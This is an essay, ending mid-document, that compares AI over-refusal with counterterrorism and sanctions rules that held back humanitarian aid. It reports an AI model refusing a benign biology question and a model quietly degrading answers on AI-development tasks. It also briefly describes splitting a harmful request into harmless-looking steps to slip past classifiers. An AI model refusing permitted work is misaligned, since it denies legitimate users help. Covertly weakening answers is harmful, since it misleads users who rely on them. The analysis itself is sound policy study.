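# The costs of over-refusal and the design of exemptions in AI misuse policies

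## What is over-refusal, and what has it to do with sanctions law?

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system declines, or gives a weakened answer to, a legitimate request that the provider's policy did not need to block. Companies that sell access to large language models forbid people to use them for building weapons or breaking into computers, but the systems that enforce these bans also stop some biologists, security engineers and ordinary users. Aid organisations have had a similar problem since the early 2000s, when governments tightened the rules on money that might reach terrorists or sanctioned states, and banks began to turn away charities as well.

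In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked Claude Opus 5.5, made by the US company Anthropic, to research how saponin breaks open mammalian cells and why the method works best in high salt. Saponin is a soap-like plant compound, and the question comes from clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the DNA in a patient's sample to look for the microbe behind an illness. Removing the human DNA first makes the microbe easier to find. Claude refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick and his colleague Bede Constantinides described the episode in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), on Constantinides's blog, bede.im, and reported that the earlier Opus 5 had answered the same prompt. This was only one prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often such refusals happen.

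The aid case is from 2015. Frances Guy, Middle East head of the British charity Christian Aid, had money and partners for a field kitchen to feed hundreds of displaced people in Syria. The charity's bank, Standard Chartered, refused to transfer the $50,000. Guy had promised to track the funds, but the bank doubted that it could trace them because she planned to send them by hawala, a trust-based system in which a broker in one country takes the cash and a broker in another pays it out. She dropped the project. Her account appears in a Bloomberg article that the Gulf Times reprinted as *Why banks like HSBC won't transmit money to charities*.

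Both refusals came from rules aimed at a small number of dangerous people, and in both cases a private company had to apply the rule without knowing what the person asking intended. A weapon-maker could have typed Quick's question. To a bank employee in London, a payment to a kitchen supplier in Syria can look much like one to an armed group's front company. Each company also had far more to lose by wrongly agreeing to a request than by wrongly refusing it. Standard Chartered had already paid almost $1 billion to settle US sanctions cases, and it could have lost its American banking licence for a repeat offence.

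### The layers of an AI misuse policy

The top layer is a written document. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to design or produce biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to modify a biological agent so that it spreads more easily or kills more people. It also bans looking for or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission. The hacking ban has an exemption, or carve-out, which is a rule that excludes defined people or activities from a prohibition. It allows security research on one's own systems, with the owner's permission, or within an authorised bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has similar bans on weapons work and malicious cyber activity, and adds that the company may grant particular partners exceptions case by case.

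Few users read these documents, and most encounter the policy through the model's behaviour. Developers train models to refuse, and Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes the usual methods. In one, developers collect examples of good behaviour, including refusals to explain how to make a bioweapon, and train the model to imitate them. In another, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic also has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a set of written principles (Fortune, 2026). One of Anthropic's principles is that Claude should never give "significant uplift" to a bioweapons attack. Uplift means the help a system gives a malicious user beyond what that person could get elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) tells its models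 to follow instructions except in categories that call for refusal or for a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Training gives a model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden questions, which is part of why it can refuse a harmless question that resembles a harmful one.

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the model, that reads requests and answers and blocks any it assigns to a restricted category. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the one for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Staff wrote rules separating restricted from permitted content, generated training examples from the rules, trained a smaller AI system on them, and tested it, including against attempts to trick it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifier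 also checks files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

Anthropic deliberately blocks more than the content it considers harmful or ambiguous. It adds a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that a provider blocks so that fewer harmful ones slip through. At launch, the margin for Fable 5 covered almost all of biology. Anthropic narrowed it in August 2026, mainly for health and classroom questions, but kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. The margin makes the word "need" in the definition of over-refusal open to dispute. A provider can concede that a request was harmless and still maintain that it had to block the whole band because its classifier could not yet make finer distinctions. The real disagreement between providers and the scientists who complain about them is over how wide the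 band must be.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user may still get an answer through a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Blocked biology questions to Fable 5 went to Opus 5, and the user saw a notice and a label showing which model had replied. Software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got no automatic switch unless they had set one up. Fallback reduces the harm of a false alarm, but users who wanted the stronger model's abilities still lose something, and how much depends on the task.

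Providers can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had disclosed, deep in the 319-page safety document for Fable 5, that the model would quietly downgrade its responses to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Researchers objected within hours. Anthropic's later help page lists a narrow set of such tasks among those that cause a visible switch. Hidden over-refusal is probably the hardest form to study, because the person affected has no refusal to report. It may also do more damage than an open refusal, because the user may rely on the weakened answer. The Frontier Model Forum lists covert slowing or degrading of answers as a proposed safeguard and warns that it could badly mislead legitimate users.

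The last layer concerns the account. Anthropic may warn users or slow, suspend or terminate their access, though under its policy running into a block is not by itself a sign of a violation. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI uses automated tools to flag accounts, assesses the flagged accounts, and can revoke access; users can appeal. Both companies can also loosen the rules for people they have approved. Trusted access is the general name for a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions or a more capable model than the public gets. Anthropic runs one for security work and another for the life sciences.

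How strict these restrictions are depends on the model. Companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. This helps explain why a newer model can refuse what an older one answered. According to the notice to users that Constantinides and Quick reproduce, Opus 5.5 "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result".

### False positives, false negatives and dual use

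A false positive is a legitimate request that the system blocks. Quick's question about saponin appears to be an example from biology. In cybersecurity, a defender trying to fix a heap overflow, a common kind of memory error, might ask how attackers exploit it and be refused. A false negative is a harmful request that the system lets through. A scientist in a state weapons programme might describe work on a pathogen as vaccine research and receive full help. An attacker who wants a port scanner, a tool that finds open entrances to a computer, might ask for a script that lists numbers and then for code that connects to one given port. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, uses the scanner example to show how easily a person can split a suspicious request into innocent-looking steps.

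Both errors persist because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A company's own security staff run port scanners to find what an intruder would find. The beneficial and harmful uses differ in purpose, and the text of a request is weak evidence of purpose. Credentials help less than one might hope. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

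When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand. It will block about 1,000 legitimate requests along with the 9 harmful ones. The provider could truthfully say that 99.9% of legitimate requests got through, even though more than 99% of the blocks were mistakes. A bank screening transfers for terrorist money has the same problem.

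### The vocabulary of sanctions

Sanctions are restrictions that governments, the European Union or the UN Security Council place on states, organisations or people for purposes such as forcing political change or stopping the spread of weapons. Sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s devastated the civilian population, and since then governments have mostly aimed them at named targets on a list. In *Making Sanctions Smarter*, a paper for the International Peace Institute, Debarre (2019) singles out the asset freeze as especially troublesome for aid workers. An asset freeze forbids anyone to make funds or other assets available, directly or indirectly, to a listed person or group. An aid agency that pays a road toll to a listed armed group, or rents a warehouse from one, may therefore be in breach even if it delivers only aid.

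Terrorist designation means putting a person or group on such a list because of terrorism. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the main American sanctions lists. The lists address a real danger. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Dismantles Major Hamas Financing Network* announced the designation of a member of Hamas's military wing and others over a scheme that used sham charities and cryptocurrency to fund the group.

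US law also makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. This includes money, training, transport and expert advice, but not medicine. Prosecutors need not prove that the giver wanted to further violence, only that they knew about the designation or the group's terrorism. In 2009 five leaders of the Holy Land Foundation, once the largest Muslim charity in the United States, went to prison for channelling millions of dollars to Hamas. In 2026 the Charity Commission's *Investigation launched into international aid charity over alleged links with Hamas* reported that an employee of an organisation that helps a British charity deliver aid in Gaza had been charged in the US with conspiring to provide material support. The charge has not yet been proved. Anthropic uses the same phrase in its AI policy, which forbids users to provide material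 support to people or groups associated with violent extremism.

Governments soften these prohibitions with exemptions and licences. A licence is permission to do what is otherwise prohibited. A general licence is open to anyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence goes to a named applicant. US rules formally gave aid groups a general licence for work in North Korea that meets basic human needs, but Debarre found that after a 2016 executive order, American groups needed a specific licence for virtually every shipment of life-saving aid. Debarre reserves "exemption" for permission one must apply for and calls a standing carve-out an "exception", but other writers use "exemption" for both.

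Anthropic's carve-out for authorised security research resembles a general licence in sanctions law, and OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions resemble specific licences. These exemptions have the same weakness as the licences, because they permit an activity without obliging the intermediary to allow it. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, may comply fully with Anthropic's policy and still trigger the classifier, which cannot check the contract.

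Three terms from the aid world describe what happens in that gap. Overcompliance is avoiding lawful activity for fear of breaking a rule. *Banks decline legal transfers to Syria because of sanctions risks*, a barrister's note (Lester, 2016), points to reports of banks blocking charities' lawful payments, and Export Law Blog drew the same lesson from the Christian Aid case. (The United States has since removed the last major sanctions on Syria, according to Charity & Security Network's *C&SN Bi-weekly Newsletter* (2026).) De-risking is a bank closing accounts or refusing payments for a whole class of customers instead of assessing each one. The term can oversimplify a bank's decision. HSBC closed the accounts of Islamic Relief, the largest Muslim charity in Britain, after reviewing the charity for months; it apparently wanted an assurance that no charity working in a war zone could give. A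 chilling effect occurs when people give up legitimate activity because they expect to be blocked, suspected or punished. Debarre's example is an aid organisation that decides not to deal with an armed group at all, and so loses access to everyone living in the territory the group controls.

### An analogy, and three costs to measure

The analogy between AI misuse policies and sanctions needs testing before anyone borrows remedies from it. Banks apply rules that states wrote, under threat of prosecution. AI companies mostly write their own, so when Anthropic blocked nearly all biology it was following its own decision, and "overcompliance" may be the wrong word. The two also differ in the effects of leakage, which is when restricted benefits or capabilities reach people the restriction was meant to exclude. Aid workers usually call this diversion. A stolen sack of flour feeds a limited number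 of fighters, whereas a working weapon design can be copied without limit. If the worst case in AI is that much worse, a level of wrongful blocking that would be indefensible for food aid might be defensible for virology.

In both AI policy and sanctions law, "the cost of over-blocking" can refer to three things. The first is blocked requests, such as a refused prompt or a refused transfer. Providers and banks have logs of these, but someone still has to judge which requests were legitimate. The second is excluded users, such as a charity that loses its account or a researcher who cannot pass a verification check. Sanctions affect AI policy directly here, because some developers screen out users in sanctioned countries, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that sanctions lists often do not match actual threats perfectly. The third is work never attempted, such as an aid project nobody proposes,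 or an experiment a biologist plans without AI after a few refusals.

These costs can move in opposite directions. If discouraged biologists stop asking, the count of blocked requests falls and the classifier appears to have improved. Similarly, if a bank closes every charity's account, its count of refused charity transfers falls to zero, even though the charities can no longer bank there.

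## How did counterterrorism and sanctions rules hold back legitimate aid?

Governments banned support for terrorist groups in very broad terms and wrote the bans into their grants. Banks, which were subject to the same laws, became wary of taking charities as customers. Aid groups then dropped work they thought might get them into trouble, including work that was legal.

### The prohibition

On 28 September 2001, UN Security Council Resolution 1373 ordered states to stop anyone in their territory from making money, economic resources or financial services available, "directly or indirectly", to people who commit terrorist acts. Mackintosh and Duplat (2013) note in *Study of the Impact of Donor Counter-Terrorism Measures on Principled Humanitarian Action* that the resolution had no exemption for humanitarian aid. The Norwegian Refugee Council and the UN's humanitarian office commissioned the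 study, which draws on more than 170 telephone interviews and on fieldwork in Somalia and the Palestinian territories.

The United States already had strict laws of its own. The statute behind most American sanctions exempts donations of food, clothing and medicine, but a president can override the exemption. Bill Clinton did so in 1995 for a list of groups that included Hamas, and Barack Obama did so in 2010 for Somalia. Congress also banned material support in 1996, a crime that now carries up to 20 years in prison. The ban covers "training", defined as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and "expert advice or assistance", defined as advice drawn from specialised knowledge.

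The Supreme Court decided how broadly those words apply in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project, a human-rights group in Los Angeles, wanted to work with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group in Turkey that the State Department had designated. It planned to teach PKK members how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the UN for relief. Other plaintiffs had similar plans for the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. The plaintiffs argued that the statute was too vague and that it violated freedom of speech and association when applied to work like theirs.

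The plaintiffs lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts found that the law was not vague in this case, since petitioning the UN is plainly a specific skill. He accepted that the government was restricting speech because of what it communicated, but upheld the restriction. His main reason was that help with a group's peaceful activities frees money and people for its violent ones. He added that such help gives the group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit and raise funds, and that it strains relations with allies such as Turkey. He also argued that the skills themselves could serve violence, since the PKK might open negotiations to buy time while it recovered from a setback, or use what it had learned to obtain relief money and spend it on weapons. Roberts deferred heavily to Congress and the State Department on these points and did not ask for hard proof.

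The ruling still allows anyone in the United States to speak or write in favour of the PKK independently, because the statute covers only support given to the group, coordinated with it or directed by it. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the majority had accepted the fungibility argument too easily. Giving a group cash frees up its other cash, but he saw no evidence that teaching it to petition the UN has a similar effect. He would have required prosecutors to show that the teacher knew or intended that the lesson would further terrorism.

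Aid workers seem to have known more about the ruling's severity than about its limits. Mackintosh and Duplat found that most of those in the Palestinian territories knew of the case but not its details. One European aid group lost a recruit, a US permanent resident, who feared for her immigration status after the decision. Yet none of the criminal laws or sanctions Mackintosh and Duplat examined prohibits simply talking to a listed group.

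### Grant clauses and vetting

Donor governments passed the prohibition on to aid groups through funding contracts. By 2013 Australia, Canada and the United States were putting counterterrorism clauses into all their funding agreements, and these usually required aid groups to impose the same terms on local partners and subcontractors. Some clauses asked only for "best endeavours" or "appropriate steps", wording that some donors chose deliberately to allow for conditions in the field. But aid groups had to work out for themselves which steps were appropriate, and they could lose their funding or face charges if they guessed wrong.

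Asking donors for guidance did not always help. One donor agreed orally that an aid group could share a list of beneficiaries with ministry officials in Gaza, then declined to put this in writing. Some donor staff in the region feared that a clear answer from their capitals would make the work impossible. Aid groups sometimes preferred vagueness too. *Pilot Empirical Survey Study on the Impact of Counterterrorism Measures* (Burniske and Modirzadeh, 2017) describes a long-running argument among aid groups over whether to seek clarity at all, since asking for guidance might bring stricter enforcement.

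Several donors also required vetting, which means checking the names of staff, partners and suppliers against government lists. US-funded groups in the Palestinian territories had to vet everyone who attended a training course of more than five days, so some shortened their courses. Another group delayed a project while it collected passport details from all 45 members of a school's board, many of whom lived in different countries. One organisation calculated that a single check took six minutes. At that rate, checking 1,000 beneficiaries would take 100 hours (Mackintosh and Duplat give ten hours, apparently a slip).

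In certain circumstances, the US rules extended to beneficiaries, and a person flagged for links to terrorism could lose individual assistance. Aid groups object to this more than to anything else in the contracts. They are supposed to help people according to need alone, and they depend on armed groups seeing them as neutral. If they collect names for a foreign government, they may look like informants. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that held much of southern Somalia, accused agencies of "collecting data" when it expelled sixteen of them in November 2011, although the United States had already postponed its vetting plan for Somalia.

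Even when aid groups had permission to work, it could be too narrow to use or impossible to renew. A US-funded water project in Gaza needed a waiver to deal with the local water utility, because municipalities run by Hamas had appointed most of the utility's board. The project got the waiver, but it did not allow contact with officials of the municipality that would receive the water. Another group had to cut its work in Gaza within a month when its American affiliate could not renew its US Treasury licence. The cuts to school lunches, medical supplies and a sponsorship programme for orphans affected about 14,000 people.

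### Banks

An aid group with a grant and a licence still needs a bank to move the money. Banks saw charities as high-risk customers, partly because charities worked in the same places as armed groups, and the banks earned little from their accounts. Eckert (2018), in *International and Domestic Implications of De-Risking*, told a committee of the US Congress that bank examiners kept treating all charities as risky, even after officials in Washington had said otherwise.

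Banks also screened customers with commercial databases that mixed official lists with press reports and unconfirmed internet material. If a blog mentioned a charity alongside a listed person, the software could flag the charity for "adverse publicity". According to Mackintosh and Duplat, some private banks admitted in confidence that they would not transfer money for international Muslim charities, even to countries under no sanctions. The charities had no right to a review, and some kept quiet about blocked transfers because publicity might deter other banks.

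The most common problem was delay, which in an emergency can be as bad as refusal. Eckert describes a transfer for a hospital in Aleppo that took six months, by which time the siege of the city had ended. In another of her cases, a Syrian hospital reportedly ran out of fuel while it waited for money, and staff suspected that patients had died as a result. *Adding to the evidence* (McCarthy, 2021), a survey report for the European aid network VOICE, describes hospital staff in a country at war who went on strike because a bank would not let an aid group pay them.

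Charities found ways around the banks, often less transparent ones. When they could not send money in time, 42% of the US nonprofits in Eckert's research carried cash and nearly 30% used money remitters. One VOICE member occasionally used unregulated transfer services to reach an area outside government control, and had decided not to tell its bank. Cash is far harder for investigators to trace than a wire transfer, so in these cases the rules worked against their purpose.

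### Aid groups limiting themselves

The last step, in which aid groups limit their own work, leaves the fewest records. One aid worker told Burniske and Modirzadeh that their organisation did not look into working in the parts of northern Syria held by Islamic State. Working there might have been possible in theory, but it would have required meeting the group's representatives. In Somalia, some Islamic charities gave out goods instead of cash, often on legal advice, because they feared the consequences if any cash was diverted.

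Total spending may not show this kind of loss. The overall amount of aid to Gaza does not seem to have fallen much, but Mackintosh and Duplat concluded that aid groups there designed their programmes first to avoid contact with Hamas and only then to meet needs. Some people went without help because Hamas ran their school or town hall.

The most recent evidence comes from *The Human Rights Impacts of Administrative Measures to Counter Terrorism* (Tomaszewski and Makari, 2025), a UN submission by the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group for nonprofits. It draws on a discussion with 24 representatives of US organisations. In one case, students sold their own art to buy food for people in Gaza, but suspended the effort when they learned how much vetting the law required. Another small group gave up its plan to register as a tax-exempt charity and kept sending aid only through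 family and friends, which severely limited its reach.

Both groups pulled back after someone had explained the rules to them, so they weren't acting out of ignorance. Among Burniske and Modirzadeh's respondents, 88% said that more guidance would be useful, and for large organisations it may be. But a volunteer group without a compliance budget may only learn from it that it can't afford to comply. Small nonprofits are not exempt from US sanctions law and can be penalised for unintentional breaches.

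Tomaszewski and Makari added to this account in December 2025. By then the United States had put drug cartels on its terrorist lists, and in November it had announced the designation of four antifa groups in Germany, Italy and Greece. Each new designation adds to the places and movements that nonprofits have to approach with care. They also argue that the government intends the chilling effect, at least for groups that oppose its policies. A roundtable of affected organisations can show that people are afraid, but it isn't good evidence of what officials intended.

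### Somalia, 2008 to 2011

The State Department designated al-Shabaab a terrorist organization in February 2008. From then on, a single diverted delivery or a payment to a local official could be a crime under US law, and USAID, the government's aid agency, could be liable along with the groups it funded. In mid-2009 USAID stopped processing new humanitarian grants for Somalia and did not renew existing ones. Officials and aid workers told Mackintosh and Duplat that the agency was worried about breaking the law. USAID took seven months to agree on new terms with its partners.

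US humanitarian funding for Somalia fell 88% in two years, from about $237 million in 2008 to $99 million in 2009 and $29 million in 2010. Most of what remained went to the north, where needs were less acute. Over the same period, the combined contributions of the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom rose by 18%. All of these donors faced the same armed group and the same dangers, so the comparison, which is about the closest thing to a control group in this literature, is fairly good evidence that American law and policy caused the American cut.

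In September 2009 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) distributed 22,168 tonnes of food to 1.3 million people, but it needed 48,000 tonnes for three million. The WFP confirmed that the shortfall in American aid had affected deliveries, though grants agreed earlier reduced the effect. In November it suspended all work in al-Shabaab's territory. Some observers suspected that it wanted to avoid liability under US law, while the WFP blamed al-Shabaab's restrictions. Al-Shabaab formally expelled it in January 2010.

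In March 2010 the Security Council exempted payments for urgent humanitarian aid from its sanctions on Somalia, and most of the jurisdictions that Mackintosh and Duplat examined copied the exemption into their law. The United States imposed its sanctions the following month without the exemption. Even where the exemption applied, separate criminal laws against supporting terrorists could still apply to aid workers.

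Meanwhile, drought was setting in. Two famine-warning services, one of them USAID's own, issued repeated alerts in 2010 and early 2011, but the UN's appeal for 2011 was 23% smaller than its appeal for 2010. An official evaluation of the response, which Mackintosh and Duplat quote, found that a shortage of funds from August 2010 to June 2011 had seriously limited early action. It attributed the shortage to a poor funding climate, the American restrictions, and the caution of donors who had just read a report by UN monitors on aid diversion.

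In July 2011 the UN declared a famine in two areas of southern Somalia, and later extended the declaration to six, with an estimated 750,000 people affected. On 29 July the US Treasury issued a licence that let USAID, the State Department and their grantees deliver urgent aid even if al-Shabaab received some benefit. A few days later the State Department said that "good faith efforts" to deliver food would not risk prosecution. This did little to reassure lawyers for aid groups, because the statement did not bind the Department of Justice, which brings material support cases. The licence also did not cover American charities funded entirely by private money.

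Even so, donors eventually covered 86% of the UN's appeal, which the UN had doubled to more than $1 billion in August. One aid group increased its budget fifteenfold within a few months. Its donor asked it to deliver planeloads of goods that the group had never ordered and could not inspect until they landed in Mogadishu.

Mackintosh and Duplat emphasise this reversal. They argue that neither the conditions for delivering aid nor the counterterrorism rules changed significantly during 2011, and that donors and aid groups became more willing to take risks because people were visibly starving. This slightly overstates the case, since the July licence did change what USAID could pay for. But the criminal statute did not change that year, and organisations that had held back because of it now went ahead. A good part of the earlier restraint must therefore have come from how people read the law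 and what they feared.

It is much less clear whether the rules helped to cause the famine. Mackintosh and Duplat thought it "impossible to determine" how much the fall in aid had contributed, and added only that some relationship "cannot be discounted". Drought and conflict contributed, donors and agencies were slow to act on the warnings, and, above all, al-Shabaab kept aid out. In both their case studies, the researchers judged that restrictions imposed by whoever controlled the territory affected people's lives far more than counterterrorism measures did. Even with full American funding, much of the food might not have reached the worst-hit districts.

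These causes are hard to separate. Al-Shabaab expelled two American aid groups within months of the US designation, which may have been part of the reason. But aid agencies in Somalia had spent two decades working too closely with political and military efforts, and al-Shabaab might have distrusted them anyway.

### What the surveys found

Somalia was an extreme case, and evidence from a famine is a poor guide to ordinary years. The broader evidence comes mainly from surveys. *Detrimental Impacts* (2021), by InterAction, an alliance of aid groups, is also relevant, although it catalogues harms found in earlier publications.

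| Source | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Eckert | Telephone interviews with a random sample of 305 US nonprofits | About two-thirds of nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services |
| Burniske and Modirzadeh | About 500 online responses from nearly 50 countries and territories | 69% said that counterterrorism measures had chilled or curtailed their work |
| McCarthy | Survey answers from 34 of VOICE's 88 member organisations, plus 12 interviews | 42% had postponed or cancelled programmes |
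| InterAction | Review of more than 50 publications | 203 harmful effects, 107 of them on operations |

Eckert's 2017 figures are the most trustworthy because George Mason University drew the sample at random. With a margin of error of 5.4 points, the true share of nonprofits with banking problems is around 61 to 72%. Most of the problems were fairly mild. Delayed transfers affected 37% of the nonprofits, about a third had paid higher fees, and 26% had received unusual requests for documents. Banks had refused to open accounts for 10% and had closed the accounts of 6%. Only 15% had problems constantly or regularly. The survey could not establish what caused the problems, and some of the higher fees may have had nothing to do with terrorism. The Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, commissioned the research.

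The Harvard survey by Burniske and Modirzadeh, which they call a pilot, is weaker evidence. They sent a link to about 175 aid organisations, to professional networks and to a working group of some 110 people already engaged with the subject. Nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Only 38% said their organisation had forgone, altered or stopped any activity because of counterterrorism laws, well below the 69%, so for many respondents a "chilled" programme must have been one that went ahead with more delay or worry. A further 19% saw no change, and 9% said the measures had improved their work.

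The percentages in McCarthy's list of effects don't match whole numbers of organisations out of 34, but they all do out of 26, which suggests that some members skipped the question. If so, the 42% that postponed or cancelled programmes were only eleven organisations. Her report is more useful for its detail on costs. One member spent roughly €309,000 a year on screening, made up of €69,000 for software licences, €120,000 for three staff, and €120,000 for legal advice and coordination. Another waited eight months for an official permit and had to return the donor's money because it could no longer buy the goods in time.

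InterAction counted only harmful effects, so its catalogue could not have shown a benefit. In 78 of the 203 entries, the original publication did not identify whose policy had caused the harm. Nearly half of the entries concern Somalia and the Palestinian territories, the two places that Mackintosh and Duplat had studied. This concentration probably reflects where researchers went as much as where the damage was worst.

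The sources are also connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Pantuliano, Mackintosh and colleagues, in *Counter-terrorism and humanitarian action*, had already reported that donors were attaching counterterrorism conditions to their funding and that the rules were raising costs and slowing operations. Mackintosh then co-wrote the 2013 study, and Burniske and Modirzadeh built on that study when they planned their survey.

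Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported by people who want the rules relaxed. That matters less for claims that a transfer arrived late or a project was dropped, which aid managers know about and can prove with records. They are poorer judges of whether the law required the bank's decision, and they usually can't say what happened to the people who went without help. Mackintosh and Duplat did not try to measure the effect on those people. They assumed that less aid, or worse aid, hurts the people who need it, which is reasonable but doesn't show how large the harm is.

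### The security case

The danger that aid would reach terrorist groups was real, as the Holy Land Foundation case showed. In Somalia, UN monitors reported in 2012 that aid agencies faced "sophisticated strategies" to capture their supplies, and that they often could not check whether the intended recipients had received anything or even existed. US officials defended vetting by saying it had already found people with "terrorist associations" among applicants for humanitarian funding. Some aid workers agreed that the pressure did good, including the head of one large organisation in Somalia, who said that the sanctions had improved accountability. Roberts's fungibility argument is also much more persuasive for food and cash than for lessons in international law, since an armed group that taxes a food convoy has more to spend on fighting.

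The case for treating charities in general as suspect is weaker. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, called nonprofits "particularly vulnerable" in 2001 and withdrew the phrase in 2016. Eckert cites a British government assessment that rated the risk of terrorist financing through nonprofits as low overall, though significantly higher in parts of the sector. According to a 2015 American assessment, the main threat came from sham charities rather than real ones. Aid workers in Somalia told Mackintosh and Duplat that diversion was about as common in areas held by the Western-backed government, but that donors seemed to worry about it less there.

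Governments also point out that they have rarely, if ever, prosecuted humanitarian workers under these laws. Burniske and Modirzadeh report that discussions tend to stall at this point, because officials want to see concrete legal harm, while aid groups are uncomfortable relying on a prosecutor's restraint when the text of the law seems to cover what they do. Prosecutions would be rare whether the fear was exaggerated or frightened organisations had given up everything that might have led to a charge, so their rarity doesn't settle the matter. An aid group that the press links to terrorists can also lose its donors and its bank without ever going to court.

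Burniske and Modirzadeh found little empirical work on whether grant clauses and vetting reduce aid diversion or attacks. VOICE members reported that years of screening had produced very few true matches with a sanctions list and a great many false ones. McCarthy therefore doubts that screening is worth the money. She is probably right about refugees in a camp, since the lists consist mostly of leaders. It is harder to say for suppliers, because a businessman who knows that he is on a list and that the aid group will check has little reason to bid for the contract. A low number of matches could also mean that the screening works.

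## Did exemptions restore aid, and were they abused?

Exemptions removed much of the legal risk of delivering aid, and some organisations then found banks and suppliers easier to deal with. But in two small recent surveys, most nonprofits said either that their access to banks had not improved or that they could not tell. It is harder to say whether anyone abused the exemptions, because nobody seems to have measured diversion in a way that would reveal a change.

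### Four ways to permit aid

The narrowest design is the specific licence, and the UN had its own version. Under its sanctions on North Korea, on Yemen, and on ISIL (Islamic State) and al-Qaida, a group that needed an exception had to ask a Security Council committee and wait for approval before acting, according to *The Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian Carveout* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. Snyder, in a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, writes that this process used up time, money and expertise and often delayed emergency responses.

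A general licence lets an aid group go ahead without waiting for approval if it judges that it meets the terms. If the group has misread the terms, it may have broken the law. Its bank has to make the same judgement, usually with less knowledge of the work.

A US licence changes only US law, whereas an exemption in the Security Council's sanctions on a country applies to every UN member. The Council created standing exemptions of this kind for Somalia in 2010 and Afghanistan in December 2021, both years after it imposed the sanctions, and for Haiti in October 2022. An organisation working in Somalia, Yemen and North Korea therefore needed permission in Yemen and North Korea but not in Somalia.

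Resolution 2664, which the Council passed on 9 December 2022, replaced most of this patchwork with a single standing exemption from current and future UN asset freezes.

| Design | Who qualifies | For what activity | Who carries the burden of proof | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific licence, or case-by-case UN approval | The named applicant | The transactions in the application | The applicant, before acting | Depends on the permission |
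| US general licence for nonprofits (December 2022) | Any nongovernmental organisation that meets the terms | Non-commercial work that directly benefits civilians | No application; the organisation and its bank judge for themselves and answer for mistakes | Conditions differ by sanctions programme |
| UN exemption for one country | Aid providers working there | Humanitarian aid and, in Afghanistan, other basic needs | No application | UN officials report to the Council |
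| Resolution 2664 | The UN, international organisations, and aid groups with certain links to the UN | Humanitarian aid and other basic needs | No application, but providers should make reasonable efforts to limit benefits to listed groups | The UN's relief chief briefs the sanctions committees every year |

Resolution 2664 has the widest geographic reach of the four, but the US general licence is broader in some other respects. The licence also covers education, democracy building, environmental protection and peacebuilding, some of which would be hard to describe as basic human needs, and it doesn't require any connection with the UN.

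### What Resolution 2664 permits and leaves out

Ireland and the United States led the drafting. Fourteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, and India abstained. A great deal of aid was at stake. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), UN sanctions applied in nine of the ten largest operations of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in March 2023.

The resolution permits "the provision, processing or payment of funds", and the supply of goods and services, where these are necessary for timely humanitarian aid or for other work that supports basic human needs. This wording protects a bank that processes the transfer and a company that sells the medicine or drives the truck.

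The exemption covers only the UN and its agencies, international organisations, humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, and nongovernmental organisations that have government or multilateral funding and take part in UN response plans, appeals or coordination groups. Their staff, grantees and local partners also qualify while acting in that role, and a sanctions committee can add others. A charity that is funded only by private donations and works outside the UN's plans seems to fall outside the exemption unless it partners with a qualifying organisation. Small volunteer groups, which had some of the worst trouble with the counterterrorism rules, are often in this position.

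The Council also asked providers to use "reasonable efforts to minimize" any benefit to people or groups on its lists, thereby accepting that some benefit would occur. Banning all benefit would have made the exemption useless wherever a listed group collects taxes or runs the water supply.

The exemption applies only to UN asset freezes. It does not cover arms embargoes, travel bans, sanctions that governments impose on their own, or criminal laws against supporting terrorists. Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023), an article by Alice Debarre, describes the effects of these limits after the February 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria. EU and US export restrictions had no standing humanitarian exemption, so aid groups could not bring in some materials they needed to rebuild essential infrastructure. In the part of Syria controlled by the armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the US ban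 on material support ruled out certain payments, and aid groups had to limit their projects.

### How governments put it into law

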